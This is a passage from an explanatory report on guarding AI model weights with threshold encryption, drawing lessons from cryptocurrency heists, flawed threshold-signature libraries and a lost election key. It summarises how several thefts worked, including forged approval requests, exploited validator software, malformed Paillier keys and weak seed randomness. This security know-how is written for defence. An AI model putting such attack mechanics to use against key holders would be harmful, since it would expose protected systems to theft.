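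Calling the engineer would not necessarily prevent this, because the engineer did make a request. Bybit's signers were also expecting a transfer that day. The approver and the engineer would have to compare the contents, for instance by each computing a hash on a separate device and reading it out, as participants in a root key ceremony do.

An approver needs to know at least four things and should be able to check each one without relying on the system that delivered the request.

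| Question | How a false request could mislead | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoint? | The page names a small test model, but the token contains the wrapped data key of the best one | A signed register with the hashes of every encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped data key |
| Which machine? | The page names a machine in the company's cluster, but the token contains a thief's public key | An inventory of machines and their public keys, under the control of people who cannot submit requests |
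| Which software? | The machine is genuine, but it runs a program that copies the weights elsewhere | A recent attestation, which is a signed hardware report of what the machine is running |
| For how long? | The page says one hour and one use, but the token has no such limits | The expiry time and number of uses in the token itself, as decoded on the approver's own device |

People cannot compare 64-character hashes reliably, so the approver's device should do it. It should decode the exact bytes it is about to sign, look up the hashes in its own copy of the register, and display a sentence such as "release the March checkpoint to machine 17, running the approved evaluation software, until 4 p.m." It should refuse to sign anything it can't decode completely. The devices also need to be independent of one another. If they all get their software and their copy of the register from one server,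 an intruder on that server can deceive every approver.

The request format should also limit what an approval can authorize. Bybit's wallet accepted almost any instruction with three signatures, so signers who thought they were approving a transfer could authorize a replacement of the wallet's code. A decryption token should be able to authorize only the release of one named data key to one named machine. Requests to export the wrapping key, register an approver or add a machine to the inventory need a different format and set of approvals, so that nobody can disguise them as routine requests.

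Under threshold decryption, the holders of the shares can enforce all this themselves. Each holder's server should check the signed request before computing its part of the decryption for the machine named in the request. If the servers instead answer any query from a central approval service, an intruder who controls that service can decrypt every checkpoint without stealing a share. Servers that answer automatically also need limits on what they release, because no person checks each request, as was the case with Binance's signing service.

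A developer can also plan revocation in advance, which Binance had to improvise. The plan should list everything that can still lead to a release, including staff credentials, unused tokens, standing permissions and registered machines, because some of these may still work after the wrapping key is changed. One person should be able to halt all releases, but restarting them should require a quorum. Syed and colleagues similarly let an intrusion alarm pause withdrawals but never approve them.

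### Where the comparison with coins breaks down

A theft of coins is visible at once because the owner's balance falls, and anyone can follow the coins from one address to the next. After the Bybit theft, the FBI published about fifty addresses so that exchanges could block payments from them. The issuers of some tokens can also freeze them, which is largely how Binance's partners secured 45 per cent of the stolen value. But Donnelly estimates that the thieves still held $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze.

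When someone copies model weights, the developer's file remains in place and no ledger records the copy. The developer may learn of the theft only from its logs, or when a rival's model behaves suspiciously like its own, or never. No issuer can freeze the copy. Bybit and Binance could start responding the same day, whereas a developer deceived by a false request might keep approving similar requests for months. A developer therefore has more reason than an exchange to check requests before approving them, because it can do less after a theft.

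Spending limits, one of the main protections for hot wallets, also work less well for weights. Syed and colleagues tested a limit of 100 units against thieves who could forge the customer's confirmation. The thieves got 90 units in payments, however many requests they made, and the rest went on reserved fees. The limit capped the loss because coins are divisible, but a limit of one checkpoint a day would still let a thief take the best model on the first day.

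In other respects, weights are easier to protect. A blockchain address doesn't reveal who controls it, and money sent to the wrong one cannot be recovered. Weights are decrypted on a machine, which can supply evidence of what software it runs. If the key holders require that evidence, a false request that sends the data key to an approved machine running approved software gains the thief little unless they can also break into that machine.

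The thief also needs the encrypted file. One transaction emptied Binance's largest wallet, but copying a 2 TB checkpoint over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes, and an unexpected transfer of that size may set off an alarm. The alarm helps only if the thief has not already taken the encrypted file, perhaps from a backup, months before asking for the key.

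## How have key shares themselves been stolen or exposed?

Bybit and Binance lost coins because people or servers approved false requests. In other thefts, attackers collected enough keys or shares to sign on their own. A threshold should prevent this by forcing attackers to break into several places, but it gives little protection against a common-cause failure, in which one break-in or bug exposes several shares at once.

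### Separate keys under one operator

The Ronin bridge moved coins between Ethereum and the online game Axie Infinity. It paid out when five of its nine validators (the servers that approve transactions) signed. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of them, and in March 2022 thieves broke into the company and took control of all four. The fifth signature came from the validator of Axie DAO, a separate organisation that had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the thieves used it. They took about $620 million, and nobody noticed for six days, until a user could not make a withdrawal.

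Harmony's Horizon bridge required only two of five keys to approve a transfer. In June 2022, thieves obtained two and took about $100 million. Harmony had encrypted the keys, but the thieves got far enough into its systems to decrypt them. Harmony then raised the threshold to four of five, which helps only if the third and fourth keys are harder to reach from the same break-in.

Unlike the Ronin and Harmony bridges, which used separate keys, the Multichain bridge used MPC custody, so its servers held shares of one key. More than $120 million left its wallets in July 2023. The team then announced that Chinese police had detained its chief executive in May, and that all the servers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account. If that is true, anyone with the account's login could reach every share, and colleagues without it could not secure the servers.

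An AI developer could repeat the mistake by storing five shares in five cloud accounts whose passwords one administrator can reset. Using five cloud providers would not help if staff log in to all of them through the same single sign-on service.

### Chainflip, November 2026

Chainflip, a protocol for swapping coins between blockchains, had spread its shares much more widely. It had 150 validators, needed 100 of them to sign, and changed the key every three days, according to White, who keeps a public log of cryptocurrency losses. Chainflip states in its documentation that no single party should ever have effective control over users' funds. A thief still took almost everything in its Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults, about $12.6 million.

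Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how a thief stole key shares, though Chainflip was still investigating and had not fully confirmed some of the steps. The thief registered as a validator with the minimum stake and never joined the group that signs. Existing validators still accepted connections from the thief's machine, because newcomers must be able to communicate with them before joining. All the validators used the same third-party networking library, which had a memory-safety flaw, a type of bug that can let incoming data overwrite parts of a program's memory. The thief apparently used this flaw to run code on validators' machines and copy the shares stored there. With enough shares, the thief could make valid signatures outside the network.

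The times below are from Chainflip's report, except the last two, which Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* adds.

| Time after registration | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | Validators begin accepting connections from the thief |
| 19 h 41 min | The thief takes 122.86 bitcoin |
| 19 h 49 min | A monitor posts an automated warning to an internal channel |
| 20 h 11 min | The thief empties the Ethereum vault |
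| 20 h 41 min | A team member raises the alarm |
| 21 h 21 min | The validators finish generating new keys |
| 21 h 53 min | The Ethereum vault switches to its new key |
| 24 h 24 min | The thief takes the last 10.48 bitcoin with the old key |

When a hundred machines all run the same vulnerable program, a thief has to develop the attack only once and can then repeat it automatically on each machine. Nothing in Chainflip's account suggests that the threshold cryptography failed. Changing the key every three days did not help, because the thief needed less than a day.

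Onchain Diary considers the ignored warning the most expensive part of the incident. The monitor was still on trial and had given false alarms, so it was not connected to the system that calls staff. But the thief emptied the Ethereum vault only 22 minutes after the warning, and the team needed an hour to change that vault's key once the first responder was online. Even with a prompt call, the team would have had to work almost three times as fast to save the Ethereum vault. A prompt call would still have given them more time to rescue the last 10.48 bitcoin, worth roughly $600,000. A Bitcoin address is tied to its key, so the old key could spend those coins until somebody moved them.

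Chainflip's monitor detected coins leaving, not the theft of the shares, and a theft of wrapping-key shares need not lead to anything so visible.

### Missing checks in threshold software

Chainflip's thief had to extract shares from many machines. A flaw in a threshold protocol can be worse, because it may let one dishonest participant obtain the whole key. Programmers have repeatedly introduced such flaws by leaving out a check that the mathematics requires.

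One flaw concerns the number that identifies each participant. In Shamir's scheme, nobody may receive the share for x = 0, because that share is the secret. In arithmetic modulo 97, the number 97 is equivalent to 0, so a participant numbered 97 would receive the secret. Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir’s Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021) lists six code libraries in which a malicious identifier could expose other users' keys, including Binance's widely copied signing library and the copy used by THORChain.

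Another missing check can lock the owner out. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024), which grew out of a review of Chainflip's signing code, describes how this can happen during distributed key generation. The participants add up their polynomials, and the sum has the degree of the highest one. If one party to a 3-of-5 key secretly uses a polynomial of degree four instead of two, recovering the key takes all five shares. Each party publishes one commitment per coefficient, so the others can catch this by checking that there are only three. If their software doesn't check, they may find out only when they try to restore a checkpoint, and the dishonest party can demand payment for its share.

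TSSHOCK, a set of attacks that the security company Verichains published in 2023, exploits carelessness in how software hashes values into the challenge for a proof. If the software simply joins the values, different lists can produce the same text. For example, "12" and "3" become "123", and so do "1" and "23". Binance's library put a dollar sign between the values, but the values could themselves contain dollar signs. An attacker could then pass off a false proof as genuine and, Verichains found, recover the private key. Auditors had reported the ambiguity years earlier as a risk of hash collisions. Encoding the length of each value fixes the problem because every list then produces a different text.

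BitForge, a flaw the custody company Fireblocks disclosed in the same year, affected software that splits keys for ECDSA, the signature scheme Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Creating an ECDSA signature involves multiplying two secrets that are each split among the holders, so the holders must compute with each other's secret numbers. Many protocols do this with Paillier encryption, which allows some arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Each holder publishes a Paillier key containing a large number that should be the product of two large primes. Vulnerable software did not require holders to prove that it was, so a dishonest holder could publish a malformed number and learn information about the other holders' shares from their replies.

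A thief used this weakness against THORChain in May 2026 and took about $10 million. According to THORChain's post-mortem, the thief joined as an ordinary validator, published a malformed key and caused 864 signing attempts to fail over two and a half days. Each failure leaked a little of another validator's share, until the thief had recovered the whole key and emptied the vault in one transaction. Failed attempts are common on a large network, and nobody was counting them by validator, which would have shown that one validator was causing a disproportionate number.

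THORChain's team had checked in late 2025 whether BitForge and TSSHOCK applied to its version of Binance's library, and concluded that neither did. THORChain calculated that the malformed key alone gave an attacker a one in 131,000 chance of learning something useful per session, or less than 1 per cent over 864 sessions. Two other flaws made the leak reliable: the software checked the two halves of a proof without linking them, and a random mask was too small to hide the value beneath it.

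THORChain describes the combination as new. Blockworks stresses that Safeheron and Fireblocks had published this class of attack and that fixes had existed for nearly three years. It also reports that Banteg, a developer who reproduced parts of the attack, did not demonstrate a complete, efficient version against a live group. The dispute affects who deserves blame, but not the remedy. By THORChain's own account, Binance's library had fixed all three flaws by 2024, and THORChain had not adopted the fixes because each seemed minor.

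Threshold ElGamal and the AES version of DiSE, which are better suited to wrapping keys, avoid the Paillier problem because their holders never compute with each other's secrets. But distributed key generation and the proofs in threshold ElGamal still need correct identifiers, polynomial degrees and encodings. THORChain is also dropping Paillier, and one candidate for its new protocol is DKLS, which uses oblivious transfer instead. Trail of Bits' *What we learned reviewing one of the first DKLs23 libraries* (2025) describes such systems as generally less prone to error, because they need simpler checks once they are protected against attackers who deliberately make some sessions fail.

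### Coldcard and predictable keys

A thief can get a key without access to the device that stores it if the key is easy to guess. Coldcard, a hardware wallet made by the Canadian company Coinkite, was supposed to use a hardware random number generator to create each wallet's seed (the random number from which all its keys derive). From March 2021, a software generator that started from predictable values created the seeds instead. On 29 July 2026, thieves began emptying Coldcard owners' wallets without touching the devices, by regenerating likely seeds on their own computers and checking which ones held coins.

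The cause was a programming error. Coinkite had set an option to zero to turn off the software generator, according to its *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026). A safety check should have stopped the build, but it tested only whether the option existed, not whether its value was zero. Both generators had the same name in the code, so the firmware compiled without errors and called the software generator. Reviewers had confirmed that the code for the hardware generator was present, but not that seed generation used it.

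Coinkite's seeds should have had 128 bits of randomness. The company estimates that seeds from older models had about 40 bits and those from newer models about 72. At ten trillion guesses a second, a cluster could try all 2^40 possibilities in about a tenth of a second and all 2^72 in about 15 years, although each guess takes more work for a wallet than for a plain key. Updating the firmware does not fix an existing seed, so owners had to create new wallets and move their coins.

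CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026) cites a count of 1,778.84 bitcoin stolen from more than 8,600 addresses. At least 15 independent reviews over five years had missed the bug. Coinkite first assumed that someone had used AI to find it, but its November post-mortem gives no evidence of this. According to Coinkite's *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation*, its own AI-assisted reviews missed the bug before the thefts, and three frontier models missed it afterwards. The company now also uses a mechanical test that fails the build unless the seed code is connected to the hardware generator.

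Most people who kept their coins under a single key were exposed, but most multisignature users were not, according to Unchained (2026). Unchained sells multisignature custody, but Bitcoin Magazine also reports that the losses came mostly from single-seed wallets. Several keys from the same faulty device model provide much less protection. Onramp, another custody firm, argues in *AI Just Cracked Coldcard's Security* (2026) that a thief could rebuild such a wallet from its configuration. The configuration lists the public keys, so the thief can guess each private key separately, and finding three weak keys takes only three times as long as finding one.

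The same bug in a device that splits a wrapping key would undermine Shamir's scheme even if the wrapping key were sound, because perfect secrecy requires truly random coefficients. If the dealer's generator can produce only 2^40 different sequences, someone with a single share of a 3-of-5 key can try them all. Each sequence gives both coefficients, which combine with the share to give one candidate for the wrapping key. The attacker can find the right candidate by checking each one against the authentication tag on a wrapped data key.

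Distributed key generation guards against predictable keys if the parties use devices from different makers, because one unpredictable contribution is enough to make the whole key unpredictable. Coldcard owners who had mixed in at least 50 private dice rolls were safe for much the same reason.

### What makes shares independent?

A developer can check whether key shares are independent by listing everything they depend on. For a 3-of-5 key, no single administrator, program, hardware supplier or network should be able to expose three shares. Each can therefore serve at most two of the five holders, so the developer needs at least three of each.

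An operator's list of who can access each share has to cover indirect access as well as logins, including anyone who can reset a password, restore a server from backup or sign on another holder's behalf. Ronin's forgotten permission would have appeared on such a list, and an expiry date would have ended it automatically. Making share holders truly independent may require an outside organisation to hold some shares, which costs money and slows every operation that needs its approval.

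Separate code is harder to obtain. Without a NIST standard for threshold schemes, a developer cannot simply buy three compatible programs. It might have to pay for two more implementations of one protocol and test them against each other. A cheaper option is to wrap each data key under one threshold scheme, then again under another that uses different software and mathematics. THORChain is considering a similar design for its vaults, in which two keys with different signature schemes must both sign. A thief would have to break both schemes, but the owner would be locked out if either failed.

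Mixing hardware suppliers protects against a fault like Coldcard's, but staff must learn several sets of tools and follow several makers' security notices. They will also have to replace shares more often, because a flaw in any one product may expose one or two of them. The checkpoints stay safe as long as staff replace those shares before another flaw exposes more.

Restricting network connections is an easier improvement. Chainflip had to accept connections from strangers because anyone could apply to be a validator, but five holders who know each other can refuse connections from anyone else before their software processes any complicated message. They can also keep each share in an HSM instead of on the server that handles network traffic, so an intruder who took over the server could use the share only until staff removed them.

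Software updates can undo this separation. *Navigating an Emergency*, by Nunchuk, a firm that holds one key for its customers, warns that if a customer's app also held a key, a malicious update to that app could give an attacker a majority. The developer of a 3-of-5 system can update two holders first and wait before updating the others, so that a bad update cannot reach three shares at once. But the other three holders then run the old version for longer, and if the update fixes a flaw like Chainflip's, a thief needs only their three shares. For an urgent fix, the holders may therefore have to disconnect until they have installed it, and nobody can load a checkpoint in the meantime.

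## How many shares should there be, and who should hold them?

If a key is split into n shares and any t of them are enough to use it, a thief needs t shares. The owner permanently loses the key once n−t+1 shares are gone, because fewer than t remain. Raising t without adding holders therefore makes theft harder but loss more likely, while adding holders without raising t makes loss less likely but theft easier.

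### The chances of theft and loss

Let p be the chance that a thief copies a particular share within a year, and q the chance that its holder loses it. If the shares fail independently of one another, then

P(theft) = the sum, for k from t to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

P(loss) = the sum, for k from n−t+1 to n, of C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1−q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k shares from n. When p is small, the first term accounts for nearly all of the sum. A 3-of-5 key with p = 2% has ten groups of three shares, and a thief has a 1 in 125,000 chance of getting all three shares in any one group, which makes about 0.008% in total.

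The table assumes, for illustration, that each share has a 2% yearly chance of compromise and a 5% chance of loss. The last column adds a 0.1% chance that one flaw exposes every share at once.

| Arrangement | Theft | Loss | Theft with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided key | 2% | 5% | 2.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.73% | 0.22% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0008% | 14.3% | 0.10% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.12% | 0.11% |
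| 4-of-5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% | 0.10% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.0005% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0000065% | 0.38% | 0.10% |

A 3-of-3 key is almost three times as likely to be lost as an unsplit key. A 3-of-5 key is safer than a 2-of-3 key against both theft and loss, and a 4-of-7 key is safer still. The last three follow Shamir's recommendation of n = 2t−1.

The shared flaw removes most of this advantage. It raises the chance of theft for a 3-of-5 key about fourteenfold, to 0.11%, and moving to 5-of-7 lowers that only to 0.10%. One such flaw was apparently enough to defeat Chainflip's threshold of 100. Beyond three or four required shares, a developer gains more from making the shares independent than from adding more. Similarly, if a faulty update had a 0.1% chance of wiping every device, the chance of losing a 4-of-7 key would rise sixfold, to 0.12%.

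The yearly figures also depend on someone noticing each failure and replacing the share before the next year begins. If nobody does so for ten years, each share has an 18% chance of having leaked and a 40% chance of having gone missing. For a 3-of-5 key, the chance of theft over the decade is 4.6% and the chance of loss is 32%. Staff can catch missing shares by asking holders to prove that they still have them, as the recovery share holders for the DNS root do every year, but this check does not reveal whether a share has been copied.

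### High thresholds and key generation

A threshold above a simple majority also lets a minority choose the key if the holders generate it together using Pedersen's protocol for distributed key generation. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira show this in *REACTIVE*, a paper on the people who hold election keys.

One example is a 3-of-3 key where only party 1 is honest. Party 3 waits until the other two have published their commitments. It then picks a secret s and publishes g^s divided by the product of their commitments as its own commitment. The three commitments now multiply to g^s, so party 3 knows the whole key, s. It doesn't know the number behind its own commitment, so it can't deal genuine shares. But it can send party 1 a random number and adjust its remaining commitments so that party 1's check succeeds.

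The attack works whenever fewer than t honest parties check the shares. With a 5-of-7 key, three corrupt parties leave only four honest ones, so three holders could control a key that should require five. With a 3-of-5 or 4-of-7 key, the attack needs at least t corrupt parties, who could control the key anyway. A developer who wants 5-of-7 can prevent the attack by making every party prove that it knows the numbers behind its commitments, as the election software ElectionGuard does.

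### An election that nobody could count

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the results of its own leadership election. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* recounts that members voted for seven posts between 17 October and 16 November using Helios, an open-source voting system. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decryption required all three parts. Two trustees supplied their parts, but the third had irretrievably lost theirs.

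The IACR cancelled the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December. The trustee resigned, and the IACR wrote clearer procedures for trustees and changed the threshold to 2-of-3.

The IACR had required all three trustees so that no two could secretly read votes or count them early. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. A reader commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that the new threshold gives up the protection against two trustees colluding. Another reader proposed 3-of-5, which would keep that protection and survive the loss of two keys. A 3-of-4 threshold would also keep it, but would survive the loss of only one key.

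Backups are the other remedy. If each holder of a 3-of-3 key keeps two copies in separate places, each as likely to be lost or stolen as a single copy was, the chance of loss falls from 14.3% to 0.75% and the chance of theft rises from 0.0008% to 0.006%. Benaloh and colleagues also describe a simple version for three trustees sitting around a table. Each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left, so that any two trustees have all three keys between them.

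Who keeps the backups matters as much as how many there are. Benaloh and colleagues argue that if a volunteer loses a key, people will probably blame the election's organiser more than the volunteer. The organiser therefore has a strong incentive to keep copies of every key, even if they don't intend to read any votes. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens generated the shares on devices they had been given. The election administrator then kept the devices in safes, along with thumb drives containing copies of the keys. An AI developer whose executives fear losing a model could likewise keep copies of every share in a safe, and anyone who opened it would have them all.

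### StakeHound and two lost shares

StakeHound, a Swiss company, staked customers' ether, locking it up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. In December 2020 it set up a 3-of-4 key for withdrawing the ether. Fireblocks, a custody company, held two of the shares. On 29 April 2021, during a scheduled recovery drill, Fireblocks found it could not decrypt shares in its backup. Only two shares were left, one too few to withdraw 38,178 ether, then worth about $75 million.

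StakeHound sued Fireblocks in Tel Aviv that June. According to The Block's *Staking company serves Fireblocks with a lawsuit over private keys*, StakeHound alleges that Fireblocks generated its keys outside a production environment, left the keys needed to decrypt its two shares out of the backup, and then lost those keys. Fireblocks replies that the work was a one-off research project outside its normal platform and backups, that it had agreed to store the shares only temporarily, and that StakeHound ignored repeated advice to make a backup with another company.

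The case was still undecided in January 2026, according to the Celsius *Litigation Administrators' Quarterly Report* (2026). About 35,000 of the ether had come from Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that later went bankrupt. Celsius sued StakeHound and settled in 2023 for an interest in whatever StakeHound recovers from Fireblocks.

Whoever was at fault, a 3-of-4 key can survive the loss of only one share, and one company was storing two. In a t-of-n key, no holder should have more than n−t shares, so that the key survives if one holder loses all of theirs. No holder should have more than t−1 either, so that none can steal the key alone. Both limits are two for a 3-of-5 key, but a 5-of-7 key has a limit of four to prevent theft and only two to survive loss.

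The drill also came about four months after the key was created. If StakeHound is right about the missing decryption keys, a test before the first deposit would have revealed the problem while it was still possible to start again without losing any money.

### What it costs to lose a model's key

The IACR could repeat its election, but StakeHound cannot replace its key. A developer that loses a wrapping key may be able to recover only some of its models.

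If the key is lost while a model is in service, staff can copy the decrypted weights from one of the machines running it and encrypt the copy under a new key. They must do this before those machines restart, because a restarted machine would need the lost key. The copy probably lacks the optimizer's state and may store the weights at lower precision, so the developer could keep selling the model but might not be able to resume training from the same point. Old checkpoints and unreleased models may have no running copy.

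The last resort is to train the model again. RAND's figure of nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra roughly indicates the computing cost for a model of that generation, and retraining would also cause months of delay. A developer can't regain control of stolen weights by spending a similar amount.

A developer can choose a threshold by comparing the expected costs of theft and loss. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 lowers the yearly chance of theft by about 0.008 percentage points and raises the chance of loss by about 2.1 points. The change is worthwhile only if a theft would cost at least about 280 times as much as a loss. If a loss meant retraining for $200 million, a theft would have to cost at least $56 billion. If staff could restore the model from a running machine for $1 million, a theft would have to cost at least $280 million.

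A second means of recovery reduces the risk that a high threshold will lock the developer out, but it also gives thieves a second target. Suppose the developer keeps two wrapped copies of each data key, each under a separate 3-of-5 key with different holders. The chance of losing both wrapping keys is only about 0.0001% a year, but the chance that a thief gets at least one of them doubles to 0.016%.

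The calculation leaves out harm to other people. If thieves use a stolen model for cyberattacks, the victims suffer much of the harm, whereas nearly all the loss from a lost checkpoint falls on the developer. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore choose a lower threshold than the public would want. This is one argument for giving people outside the company some say.

### Deleting a model by destroying shares

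A developer may want to make a checkpoint permanently unreadable, either to retire a model it considers too dangerous to keep or to prove to a customer that a model trained on the customer's data is gone. If the holders destroy n−t+1 shares and every backup of them, nobody can decrypt any copy of the checkpoint. Security engineers call this cryptographic erasure. It works even on copies the developer cannot find, such as forgotten tapes or stolen encrypted files.

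Under a 3-of-5 threshold, three holders can make a checkpoint unrecoverable by deleting their shares, even if the other two keep theirs. They could also do this maliciously. With 5-of-7, opening a checkpoint takes five holders but destroying it takes only three. For a fixed number of shares, a higher threshold therefore makes theft harder but sabotage easier.

Several things can defeat a deletion:

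- A machine that has loaded the model may still have the data key or the decrypted weights.
- If the same wrapping key protects other models, destroying it deletes those too. A developer that expects to delete one model needs a separate wrapping key for it.
- Under threshold ElGamal, the public key survives, so anyone who later learned to compute its discrete logarithm could undo the deletion.

Proving deletion to others is harder, because a holder who destroys a smartcard in front of witnesses may already have copied it. Benaloh and colleagues propose storing election key shares in secure hardware that never exports them. After the election, the administrator tells each device to erase its share. The device then signs a report that lists every decryption it has performed and confirms the erasure. If a device fails before it can report, the other devices replace their shares without it, which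 makes its old share useless.

For model weights, an outside auditor would be able to see from the signed reports which data keys the devices had helped release before the deletion. The guarantee depends on the hardware working as advertised, so Benaloh and colleagues suggest mixing devices from several manufacturers.

### Who should hold the shares?

The formulas assume that holders fail independently, so the choice of holders matters at least as much as their number.

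| Holder | What it adds | How the share might leak | How it might be unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | They understand the requests and can be on call | They have the same managers, network and login system | Several may leave together, for instance to a new company |
| Executives | They answer for the decision to open a model | Attackers target them, and they can put pressure on staff who hold other shares | They travel, and may seldom practise the procedure |
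| Cloud provider | It runs HSMs day and night | It may also run the machines that decrypt the weights | It can have an outage or suspend the developer's account |
| Outside auditor | It does not report to the developer's managers | Its own security may be weaker | Its contract ends, and its staff may not work at night |
| Government body | It can resist commercial pressure | It may want the model for itself | It may refuse for political reasons |

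People who work together can collude more easily. A conspiracy may not even be necessary, because a chief executive who can dismiss three security officers can probably get their shares by asking. A developer should therefore count the shares each person can command, not just those they hold. By that measure, five employees in one department provide less protection than two employees, an executive, a cloud provider and an auditor.

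Giving a key share to a cloud provider that also stores the checkpoints and runs the model does little to protect the weights from that provider, since it could read them from its own machines. The share still helps protect the weights from the developer's own staff, who would have to deceive the provider as well as their colleagues. A share held by a second provider that runs none of the machines would add more independence.

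If t holders live in one country, its courts could order them to hand over enough shares to open the file. If n−t+1 live there, its government could stop anyone from opening the file by forbidding them to help. To avoid both dangers, a 4-of-7 key needs holders in at least three countries, and a 5-of-7 key needs them in at least four. Each holder should be counted under the country whose laws bind them, even if their share is stored elsewhere. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities can require a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls in another country. Spreading holders across countries protects archived checkpoints better than running models, which a court can order the developer itself to hand over.

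Distance also makes a quorum slower to assemble. If each holder has an 80% chance of responding within an hour, a 3-of-5 quorum is available 94% of the time, a 5-of-7 quorum 85% and a 3-of-3 quorum only 51%. A developer that must sometimes restore a model at night could give one or two shares to automated services, provided they check each request.

Outside holders are useful only if they can tell a proper request from an improper one. Benaloh and colleagues find that election trustees rarely have the tools or expertise to do so. Trustees typically run software from a single supplier and press the buttons they are told to, and if a curious official asked for extra decryptions, probably nobody would notice. Experts do better, but they too usually depend on equipment from one source. Ideally, trustees would bring devices and software from suppliers they had chosen and would inspect what they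 were decrypting, but Benaloh and colleagues know of no election that works this way.

An AI developer has some advantages over a small county. It needs only a few outside holders, it can pay for their training and equipment, and it can keep the same ones for years. But it has a conflict of interest, because it pays the people who are supposed to refuse its improper requests. A contract that guarantees an auditor's fee whether or not the auditor approves a request would reduce the conflict.

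### Tracing a leaked share

With Shamir's scheme, a holder can secretly sell a copy of a share at little risk, because the original stays where it was. Since 2021, cryptographers have worked on traceable secret sharing, which would let an owner identify the seller. Boneh, Partap and Rotem's *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024) argues that if fewer than t servers offer their shares for sale, the owner must be able to hold them accountable, because otherwise nothing prevents the sale.

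The usual model assumes a pirate program that contains f stolen shares. A buyer who supplies the other t−f shares receives the secret. The investigator can run the program but cannot look inside it.

The earlier 3-of-5 example, with arithmetic modulo 97, shows how such a program can reveal who made it. Suppose holders 1 and 3 put their shares into a program that needs one more. The investigator invents a share for the unused number 8. If the share's value is 0, the program outputs 88, and if the value is 1, it outputs 77. Modulo 97, this is an increase of 86, which is the Lagrange weight the program applied to the invented share. The weight depends on which other holders' shares are inside, and of the ten possible pairs, only holders 1 and 3 produce 86.

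An investigator could make up the answers, so a real scheme must back any accusation with evidence that others can check. Hoffmann notes in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* that shares in the original traceable construction grew with the square of the secret's length. Shares of a 256-bit key would be roughly 8 KB, which would be manageable for five holders. Boneh and colleagues produced the first practical constructions. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) extended tracing to more complex rules about who must combine their shares, such as requiring two security officers and a board member.

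A cautious pirate can also make the test harder. If the holders have Feldman's public commitments, the program can check each submitted share and answer only if it is valid. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) note that earlier traceable schemes assumed all distributed shares were valid, and work on combining tracing with verification. A program that stores earlier queries might also detect that it is being tested and change its answers. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for tracing such programs.

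Tracing shares does not help against t dishonest holders, because they can rebuild the key and sell that instead, and the key is the same whichever holders rebuild it. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) considers only smaller groups for this reason. In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem describe such a sale as risk-free profit for the holders. They propose a form of threshold decryption in which an investigator can trace a decryption key that a quorum has sold.

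Holders of a key that protects model weights can evade even this kind of tracing. Three dishonest holders of a 3-of-5 key can unwrap the data key for the best checkpoint and sell only the data key. The machine that saved the checkpoint chose that key at random, so it contains no trace of who unwrapped it. The holders could also sell the decrypted weights. Tracing is therefore most useful against one or two holders who sell their shares separately, and a developer still has to choose holders who are unlikely to form a dishonest quorum.

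### Custody shared between organisations

Several organisations may want joint control of a model because they paid for it together or because none trusts the others to hold it alone. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of a research proposal, describes three hospitals and a cloud provider that jointly run a model for diagnosing cancer. They generate shares of the decryption key together. If an unauthorised copy of the service appears, an investigator queries it to find out whose shares it contains, then publishes a proof that a regulator can check. Tracing ten leakers would take about 62 queries, even if the copy answered correctly only 60% of the time.

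The proposal can identify a hospital that leaks its share, but it offers less protection against the cloud provider. If the provider runs the decrypted model, someone there can use it to start a rival service without using any shares, so there is no leaked share to trace.

Switzerland already divides election keys between organisations. According to Benaloh and colleagues, Swiss Post holds four keys on four machines with different operating systems, and the cantons that organise the elections generate others. Counting the votes requires all of them. The four machines guard against a flaw in one operating system, but Swiss Post appears to employ all the teams that run them. The cantons' keys may add more independence, but less if Swiss Post also supplies their software.

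A developer could make a similar arrangement with outside institutions by nesting one split inside another, so that opening a checkpoint requires, for example, two of three employees and two of three outsiders. Suppose each side has a separate 0.1% chance of a flaw that exposes all its shares, and no flaw affects both. The yearly chance of theft is then about 0.0005%, compared with 0.11% for a 3-of-5 key with one shared flaw. The chance of loss is 1.4%, because the key is lost if either side loses two of its three shares. An ordinary 4-of-6 key would have only a 0.22% chance of loss, but three employees could open the checkpoint with one outsider.

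Two rival governments could use the same structure to store a model that neither wants the other to use alone. If each held one share and both shares were needed, the chance of accidentally losing access to the model would be nearly 10% a year. Dividing each government's part among three of its own officials, any two of whom could act, would lower that to 1.4%. Neither arrangement helps if a government refuses to cooperate or destroys its part during a dispute. Giving a neutral third party a share in a 2-of-3 key would prevent this deadlock, but the third party could also help one government open the model against the other's wishes. As long as both governments keep a veto, either can make the model permanently unusable.

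Joint custody of this kind suits a model that the parties have agreed to keep in storage, because once a machine has loaded the model, whoever controls that machine can use it without the other parties' shares. Each side would therefore want evidence of what the machine is and what software it runs before releasing its share of the key.

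## How does a machine show that it may receive the key?

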